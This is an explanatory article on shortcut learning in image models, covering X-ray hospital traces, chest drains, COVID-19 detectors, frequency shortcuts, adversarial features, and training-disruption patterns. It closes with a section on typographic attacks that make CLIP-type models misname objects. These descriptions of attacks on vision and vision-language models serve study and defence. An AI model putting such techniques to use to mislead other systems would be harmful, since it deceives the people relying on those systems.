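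The network seems to perform much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. The published figures imply that about three quarters of the comparisons behind the 0.931 score pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. A model can get all of these right by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

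A network trained to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. A second network sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays into emergency department and inpatient wards without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

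To test whether unequal disease rates cause the problem, the researchers made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
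| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia correlated with the hospital in the training data, the better the network did on X-rays from familiar hospitals and the worse it tended to do on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the network did worse there when trained on any of the four unequal sets than when trained on the balanced one.

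Combining data from the two hospitals did not appear to make the network worse, though. The network trained on all the available X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on X-rays from only one, although with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. But the combined data did make the 0.931 a very misleading estimate of how the network would perform elsewhere.

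### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. A model can then identify the condition by finding the tube, which is useless for diagnosis because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure therefore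 hides poor performance on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the network uses the drain, because lung collapses that need a drain may be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in two collections of X-rays, a model gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung to images with a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. A more direct test would be to digitally erase the drain and, as a control, erase an equal strip elsewhere.

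Developers may be able to find such a problem without labelling the drains first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and in 84% of those in a group with few errors. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays, so it can't rule out a shortcut.

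### Ink and rulers on skin images

Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested whether such markings affect a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe. In a test on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, it had a higher false alarm rate when the skin was marked. Attribution maps also suggested that the ink influenced its predictions.

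Rulers can have a similar effect. Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars to skin images and found that four kinds significantly increased a neural network's false alarms. With those four, the network correctly classified 0% to 43.9% of the harmless moles. It still found 87% to 95.7% of the melanomas, so counting only missed cancers would not have revealed the problem.

### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

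Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive and negative images from separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) repeated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 X-rays from a collection of COVID-19 images, mostly cut from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. They also built a dataset from two collections from the same region of Spain, which they expected to have fewer shortcuts.

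Networks trained on either dataset did much worse on the other dataset than on new images from their own sources. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Choosing Spanish images for both classes did not solve the problem, perhaps because the positive and negative X-rays still came from different periods and a different mix of hospitals.

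The researchers tested other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of the model wasn't the cause. Some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which could make the Spanish test harder, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

They also edited the X-rays. Attribution maps had highlighted the left and right markers, which looked different in the two sources, so they swapped these between a positive and a negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the new marker raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%, far more than the random patches typically did. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%, so other cues still supported a positive prediction.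 Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, also raised the probability, but only to about 1%.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Differences in contrast and sharpness

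Removing the markers would leave differences that affect the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built a test for two of them, contrast and sharpness:

1. They took 46,894 X-rays of healthy chests from one hospital and divided them at random into two classes.
2. They changed the sharpness of one class and trained a network to tell the classes apart. None of the images showed disease, so the network had to learn sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way.
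3. They checked that these "detectives" could not separate COVID-19 patients from others in a dataset where both groups came from the same hospitals and months. They then added the trace to one group and checked that the detectives could.
4. They ran the detectives on other COVID-19 datasets. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction means that the trace predicts the label.

On COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness detective scored 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three datasets collected by medical professionals, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on those three datasets. The detectives' scores show that COVIDx contains two usable shortcuts, but the network may also have used others that nobody tested.

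### Medical image-and-text models

Training on written reports might weaken these shortcuts, since reports describe the disease and not the equipment. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, tested this by adding symbols to chest X-rays. Each diagnosis had its own symbol, which usually matched the label during training. They then trained the models further on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

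| Model | AUC, no symbols | AUC, symbols agree with the label | AUC, symbols contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-type model | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.012 means that the convolutional network ranked almost every healthy patient above almost every sick one. The CLIP-type model did much better, but its AUC with contradictory symbols was only 0.165 before the further training, so it had learned the shortcut too. Clean images reduced its reliance on the shortcut more easily than they did the convolutional network's.

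MedCLIP is a CLIP-type model for chest X-rays. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to successive stages of its image encoder. The last probe detected collapsed lungs in the NIH's X-rays with an AUC of 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for those without one. This gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the gap of 0.17 in Oakden-Rayner's study.

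Some of the drain labels are wrong, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Another network produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected. Such errors put images with drains in the group labelled as having none, which can hide a difference between the groups.

Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a shortcut in the later stages, where predictions for patients without a collapsed lung were more confident when the image showed a drain. But they measured confidence as how far the predicted probability was from 0.5, which doesn't show whether the drain pushed the prediction towards "collapsed lung". Their results for different makes of scanner are even less certain, since one make had only four collapsed-lung cases in the test set.

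### Shortcuts in medical question sets

Many developers test vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. A device in the picture can reveal the answer, but the wording of the question is often a bigger problem. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 7,706 questions from six datasets. Thirteen open-model configurations averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

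A patient's history can legitimately point to a diagnosis, so a high score without the image isn't always a flaw. But the 62.6% is weak evidence of how well the models read medical images. Some clues were certainly illegitimate. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening out the options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Treatment traces were much rarer. The researchers confirmed nine questions in which a device or other medical material gave the answer away, and found 48 borderline cases.

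They also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored 5.2% without the image. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the set probably favours questions that models tend to get wrong without the image. The set is useful for testing whether a model needs the image, but the low score doesn't show that every shortcut is gone.

### Cameras and file formats

Ordinary photographs carry similar traces. Phones and cameras differ in how they sharpen an image and remove noise, and websites resize and compress uploaded pictures. If one seller photographs all the shoes in a dataset and another photographs all the bags, a classifier could learn to recognise the sellers' cameras.

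Detectors of AI-generated images are especially prone to this problem because their two classes nearly always come from different sources. For example, a dataset might store its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated images as PNG files. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards some fine detail, while PNG keeps every pixel unchanged. A network could separate the classes by detecting traces of the blocks, and would then be likely to classify a generated image as real if it had been saved as a JPEG.

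Image size can also help a model tell generated images from photographs. Many generators produce images in a few fixed sizes, whereas photographs vary, so shrinking them all to fit the network leaves different amounts of blur. Giving both classes the same sizes and the same range of compression before training is a better control than converting every file to PNG, which leaves existing JPEG traces in the pixels.

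Zhang and colleagues compared 1,000 real X-rays of healthy chests with 943 made by an image generator. A contrast-based detector scored 0.05, which means it separated the two sets almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. The generated X-rays looked realistic, yet a network could have identified most of them by contrast alone.

### Auditing a dataset and a model

The checks below go from the cheapest to the most demanding.

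1. *Tabulate the labels.* Count how often each label occurs at each site and in each department, and for each machine, type of view, file format, image size and compression level. Then calculate how well a rule based only on these records would predict the label, as Zech and colleagues did with their 0.861. If each class comes entirely from its own source, the only good remedy is to collect new images, because no method can tell from such data whether a difference reflects the disease or the source.
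2. *Try to predict the source from the image.* Train a network to identify the site or machine, preferably using only healthy patients so that disease can't help it. As with any probe, success shows only that the trace is there.
3. *Test on cases without the trace.* For collapsed lungs, this means patients who have no drain yet. Include healthy patients who do have the trace, and report results for each site separately. If possible, add or swap the trace as well, with a control patch of the same size.
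4. *Test at an outside site.* Choose one with different equipment and procedures, and include enough patients with the disease to give a precise result.

Audits that rely on patient and scanner records can find only what somebody recorded, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues. Frequency analysis can search for some of the unrecorded differences. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free program that summarises a collection of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should check.

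Between the second and third steps, Achara and colleagues offer a check for reliance on a trace that people can't see. They train one model to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex, and a second, "balanced" model to predict the disease from data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated. They then rank the regions of the image by their importance to each of these models and to the model under test. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model may be using the attribute. This is only a correlation, since two models can use the same region for different reasons.

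### Why an outside test can still pass

An outside test exposes a shortcut only if the link between trace and label is weaker or absent at the new site. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung at every hospital have a drain in their X-ray, and 5% of other patients do. A model that detects only drains will find 80% of the cases at each hospital and wrongly flag 5% of other patients. It will find no cases in an emergency department where patients have not been treated yet.

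Zech and colleagues warn that portable X-ray machines could cause the same problem, because hospitals generally use them for sicker patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. Shoulder position also differed in similar ways in both datasets. Some of the remaining performance at the new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

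A poor result at an outside site does not prove a shortcut either, because the new hospital may have milder cases or apply a label more or less strictly. Mount Sinai's labels, for instance, counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### Why cropping may not remove a trace

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes the metal markers and any text in the corners, but leaves any chest drain in view. It also leaves differences in noise, contrast or sharpness, which extend across the whole image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 areas, a model could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 areas, on average.

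Zhang and colleagues cite work on COVID-19 detectors in which shortcuts also remained after researchers had removed everything except the lungs from the images. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes another study that isolated the lungs and still found bias from the choice of databases.

Correcting contrast and sharpness is also risky, because signs of disease are differences in contrast and fine detail. Collecting both classes in the same way avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and the same months. Its AUC on its own test set was 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the COVIDx network. On the three outside datasets, however, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.79.

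## High-frequency and imperceptible features that predict the label

Besides scanner and camera traces, which come from how an image was made or stored, ordinary photographs contain patterns too fine or faint for people to notice. Some of these predict the label even in new photographs. Researchers study these patterns by filtering out particular levels of detail, or by changing images so slightly that people see no difference.

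### Splitting an image into coarse and fine detail

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) defines spatial frequency as the rate at which brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. A sky that fades gradually towards the horizon has low frequencies, while fur, gravel and sharp outlines have high ones.

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave is a set of parallel light and dark bands with its own spacing, direction and strength. For one colour channel X of an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, the formula is:

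F(k, l) = (1 / √(HW)) × Σ X(h, w) × e^(−2πi(kw/W + lh/H))

The sum runs over all pixels, and k and l are the numbers of times the wave repeats across and down the image. Each F(k, l) is a complex number that encodes the wave's strength and position. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 of these numbers per channel, and reversing the transform recovers the image exactly.

A filter that keeps one band of frequencies works in three steps:

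1. Transform each colour channel and arrange the numbers in a grid, with the broadest waves at the centre.
2. Draw a circle around the centre. Set everything outside it to zero to keep the coarse layout (a low-pass filter), or everything inside it to keep the fine detail (a high-pass filter).
3. Transform the result back into an image.

Some tests suppress texture by blurring images, which acts as an inexact low-pass filter. However, texture and shape do not correspond to separate frequency ranges. The broad stripes of a deckchair are a low-frequency texture, while a crisp outline is part of an object's shape but requires high frequencies.

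### Early tests with filtered images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered images to test whether networks learn what objects look like or only the statistics of their training images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One filter kept only the spatial frequencies within a radius of 11 from zero, about 37% of them. Another deleted a random 10% of the frequencies, the same ones in every image. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network.

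| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested without fine detail | Tested with random waves deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine detail | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random waves deleted | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Removing fine detail more than quadrupled the error of the network trained on the original images. The second row shows that the coarse layout was enough to classify the images, so that network depended on detail it did not need. A 92-layer network had similar results. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubt that the network learned anything more abstract than tolerance of those particular filters.

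The filtered objects were judged by eye to be still easy to recognise, but people's accuracy was not measured. Filtering also leaves faint ripples in an image, and these, rather than the missing detail, may cause some of the extra errors.

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the fine detail alone, which people can barely see. The network misclassified the coarse versions of the same photographs, which look almost like the originals. Wang, Wu and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't indicate how often it happens.

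Their broader test trained networks on one part of each CIFAR-10 image and tested them on complete images. Guessing would score 10%.

| Radius of the circle | Trained on coarse part | Trained on fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on fine detail classified at least 93% of their own training images correctly, but almost none of this accuracy carried over to complete images. Fine detail does still hold information, since networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs filtered so strongly that people see only grey can classify about half of them correctly. In the CIFAR-10 test, the coarse part of a complete image was new to the networks and may have kept them from using the fine detail.

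Changing how a network is trained can make it less sensitive to disturbances in one frequency band but more sensitive to those in another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained on images with random noise and networks trained adversarially, on images altered to fool them. Both became much less sensitive to high-frequency disturbances and more sensitive to those at the lowest frequencies. They were more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

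According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), Yin and colleagues tried disturbing the low frequencies as well during training, but this remedy failed and even lowered accuracy in fog. Researchers who report that a network is "robust" therefore need to specify which disturbances it withstands.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, usually invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these examples exploit patterns that predict the label. Many researchers had previously regarded them as flaws in the networks.

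"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every image, giving y × f(x + δ).
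- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images and the worst permitted changes push the average below zero.

Suppose a measure of ear shape averages 0.8 and no permitted change can shift it by more than 0.1. Its average stays at 0.7 or above, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern in the fur averages 0.3, but a permitted change can shift it by 0.5, so an adversary can push its average to −0.2, where it indicates the wrong class. Nothing in standard training discourages a model from using the fur pattern.

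The main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. Alter the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the image as the target. On CIFAR-10, spreading the permitted change evenly would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range.
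4. Label the altered image with the target class. The dog still looks like a dog, but its label is now "cat".
5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

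Under the fixed rule in the last row, everything a person can see in the training images is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned "things that look like dogs are cats" would get almost every test image wrong. The new network can score 43.7% only if the invisible changes contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, partly because both may have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

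It is hard to say whether these features are shortcuts. They predict the label on new photographs from the same collection, but some of the patterns could be traces of cameras or file compression that would vanish in photographs from other sources. The features become shortcuts if the model has to work when the camera or compression changes, or when someone deliberately alters the images.

### Objections to the experiment and the replies

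The first doubt is that, with random targets, altering a dog to resemble a cat might add a faint trace of visible cat features, which the new network could learn from. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target images but 6.8%, below chance, when trained on the fixed-target ones. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random targets. The original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), gives this concern as one reason for including fixed targets.

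*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others trained on the same task still classified them correctly. When he limited the change to each pixel, these examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples made in the standard way.

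Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. In the table, "hidden features" means the new network gave ordinary photographs their correct labels, and "visible object" means it gave them the shifted label a person would have learned from the training set.

| Limit on the change | Method | Hidden features | Visible object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | Standard | 33.2% | 27.3% |
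| Total size | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Each pixel | Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each pixel | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accept this result, but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing other flaws won't remove the ones that do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls those that don't come from useful features "adversarial bugs".

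The table also shows that networks in Nakkiran's tests with standard examples followed the hidden features more than the visible ones under one limit but not the other. This qualifies the claim in their reply that networks in this experiment favor the hidden features. The experiment shows that networks can learn hidden features, but which kind they prefer depends on how the researcher alters the images.

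Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be absorbing the first network's knowledge through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying the first one's internal settings and must be learning the same features, as they had proposed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise what is probably the most serious objection. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under any training method, not only when a network learns from labels. They made versions of CIFAR-10 with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels. The others taught networks to match two altered copies of an image, to fill in hidden patches or to remove noise. A simple classifier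 then measured how well the resulting internal features identified the ten classes:

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the special version / accuracy after training on the originals

Robust features scored 0.791 under the training method where they did worst, and non-robust features scored 0.307 under theirs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred well between model designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method.

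This doesn't contradict the original experiment, which was about predicting labels. A network that learns to fill in missing patches is unlikely to store a faint pattern just because it would later help separate cats from dogs. But the result undermines the stronger idea that these patterns are properties of cats in the same way that ears and tails are.

In the same study, Li and colleagues question a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who built a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network and reported that standard training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. Under a stronger attack, a classifier trained this way had an accuracy of only 18.9%, so cleaning the data doesn't seem to be enough to make a classifier robust.

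Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a different cause of adversarial examples. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and small changes to an image could exploit that interference. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, so it is still unclear whether superposition makes real networks vulnerable.

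### Finding the few frequencies that identify a class

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to assign a particular label. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the class's images and recorded how much the network's loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and deleted the rest from every test image.

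A shortcut should have two effects. The network still recognises the class, and it also starts giving that label to other images.

| Network | Class | Recognised, full image | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other images given this label, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |
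| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 90% | 54% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 94% | 70% | 23% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |

By contrast, the ResNet-18 in the first two rows recognised only 6% of trailer trucks and no wagons from their top 5%. A vision transformer recognised 92% of container ships from frequencies chosen for the stylised ResNet-18, so this shortcut seems to come more from the data than from one network's design.

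Some "container ship" answers may have another cause, because a network may assign the same label to any strange-looking image. A useful control would keep an equal number of other frequencies and count how often the same label appears.

Frequency shortcuts can use shape as well as texture. The zebra shortcut consists mainly of stripes. For Siamese cats, the network learned a simple shape cue after stylised training, because repainting the photographs had made texture useless. AugMix, which also alters images, weakened ResNet-18's zebra shortcut and strengthened its container ship shortcut.

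These shortcuts need not be high-frequency either. A further experiment used four sets of artificial images built from waves. In each set, one class was confined to a single frequency band, from the lowest in the first set to the highest in the fourth. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four sets. Networks trained on photographs often learn coarse layout first, probably because it usually predicts the label best, but they will start with fine detail if that separates a class more easily.

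Whether the stripes are a shortcut depends on what the network is used for. They are a core feature of zebras, but the network also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. The test with horses is less convincing. The correct label for a drawing or sculpture of a horse was taken to be "zebra", which ResNet-18 chose for 2.9% of them, but "ox" was also an available label and is not obviously a worse one for a horse.

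### A search across all of ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and misses sets that work only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a search in stages:

1. Divide the grid of frequencies into large squares and draw many random selections, each containing 60% of the squares.
2. Filter training images with each selection and measure the network's loss for every class.
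3. Keep the best selections for each class, divide them into smaller squares and repeat.

Each stage keeps 60% of the frequencies, so six stages leave about 5%. The search took about nine days for all 1,000 classes, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older method. On ImageNet-10, it found six classes that ResNet-18 could recognise at least 60% of the time from the remaining frequencies, while the older method had found two. The recognition rate for "ox" rose from 2% to 90%.

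The strongest case in the full ImageNet was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete images and 94% of the filtered ones. The researchers take this to mean that the network relies mostly on those few frequencies. But they counted only correct answers, not how often other images received the same label. Heavy filtering can leave mesh-like patterns, and a network that called every filtered image a window screen would score 100%. Ruling this out requires counting false answers, as the 2023 study did.

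Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes found different frequencies that produced similar line patterns. The visible pattern therefore describes a shortcut better than a fixed list of frequencies does.

The researchers then compared classes that had a shortcut with classes that did not:

| Test images | Classes with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2, newly collected photographs | More accurate |
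| ImageNet-C, with noise, blur and weather | More accurate |
| Small adversarial changes | More accurate |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | About the same |
| ImageNet-R, cartoons, paintings and toys | Less accurate |

The first three results may only mean that these classes are easier, because the networks were also better at them on the ordinary test. The reversal on ImageNet-R is more informative, since the networks should have done better on easier classes there too. The researchers attribute the reversal to texture, because most of the shortcuts they found correspond to textures, which remain recognizable fairly well under noise and blur but not when a cartoonist redraws the object.

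Having many shortcuts did not make a model worse overall. CCT, a compact transformer, had the most shortcut classes of the four models but scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 of similar ordinary accuracy. A model can use a shortcut and still learn other features that help when the shortcut fails.

### What adversarial training changes and costs

Adversarial training tries to stop a network from using non-robust features. Instead of the average loss on the images as they are, it minimises the average of the worst loss that a permitted change can cause:

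average over the training images of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training repeatedly alters each batch of images to try to make the current network misclassify them, then trains the network on the altered copies with their correct labels. The network can then no longer reliably lower its loss by using patterns that a small change can reverse.

Early results from Wang, Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show this trade-off. The last three columns give accuracy under attack, with the largest change allowed to any pixel given on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training used changes of up to 0.03.

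| Network | Unaltered images | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard, filters smoothed afterwards | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 15 points and protected mainly against changes of the size used in training. It also made the network's first filters smoother, so they responded less to fine detail. Smoothing a standard network's filters directly gave far less protection against changes of size 0.03. Against changes of size 0.09, the smoothed network did better than the adversarially trained one, though both scored below the 10% expected from guessing. Smoother filters therefore explain little of the protection that adversarial training gives at 0.03.

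Adversarial training can reduce accuracy in some ordinary conditions. In line with Yin and colleagues' findings, it has lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. It also does not narrow the background gap. A high score against adversarial attacks therefore doesn't show that a model will handle fog or unusual backgrounds well.

### Patterns added to stop a model from learning

The relabelling experiment can be turned into an attack on training data. Nakkiran points out that an adversary could keep every label correct and invisibly alter each cat photograph towards "deer". A network trained on these images would learn to associate the hidden features of deer with the label "cat", and would label ordinary deer as cats. From the 43.7% in the original experiment, he calculates that such a network would give the same share of ordinary test images the wrong labels the adversary chose.

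Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) tried a simpler version in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, to let people publish photographs that are useless for training. They gave each class its own pattern, so that a network could learn the pattern and ignore the objects. One kind of pattern set an average of 22 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image to maximum brightness. Another was a half-transparent handwritten number, and a third slightly brightened or darkened overlapping squares of the image.

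On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from above 70% to 40% or less with each pattern. On ImageNet, the bright pixels and the numbers reduced it from more than 50% to less than 30%, while accuracy on the altered training images reached 90% at most. The bright pixels still worked when the researchers added noise or varied the training images heavily. The brightness pattern did not work under heavy variation at its weaker setting, and the researchers suggest making it stronger and more visible.

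These experiments altered the whole training set, which a single photographer cannot do. If most pictures of a class come from other sources and lack the pattern, a network still has to learn what the object looks like. The tests also date from 2021 and used small networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence that such patterns would stop a model trained in 2026 from learning from the photographs.

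## Written words that override the picture in vision-language models

A handwritten note can make a CLIP-type model misname an object in plain view, which researchers call a typographic attack. The wrong answer depends on what the word means, so a note reading "taxi" moves the answer towards "taxi". This differs from the carton watermark, which made "carton" a more likely answer because similar characters appeared in that class's training pictures.

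### Why matching captions teaches a model to read

CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, with all lists the same length. Training makes a picture's list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. Many web pictures contain writing, and Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) cite a figure of 50% for the LAION-2B training collection in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. If a shop's photograph shows a box printed with "iPod" and the caption also includes that word, recognising the letters is an easy way to match the two. Training therefore rewards reading, though this is not its stated aim.

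CLIP classifies a picture by converting it and each label into a list of numbers, then choosing the label whose list is closest to the picture's. The picture's list represents both the objects and any writing, so the writing can outweigh the objects. The word "iPod" written in a picture moves the picture's list towards the list for the label "iPod". If the list moves far enough, CLIP chooses that label instead of the correct one.

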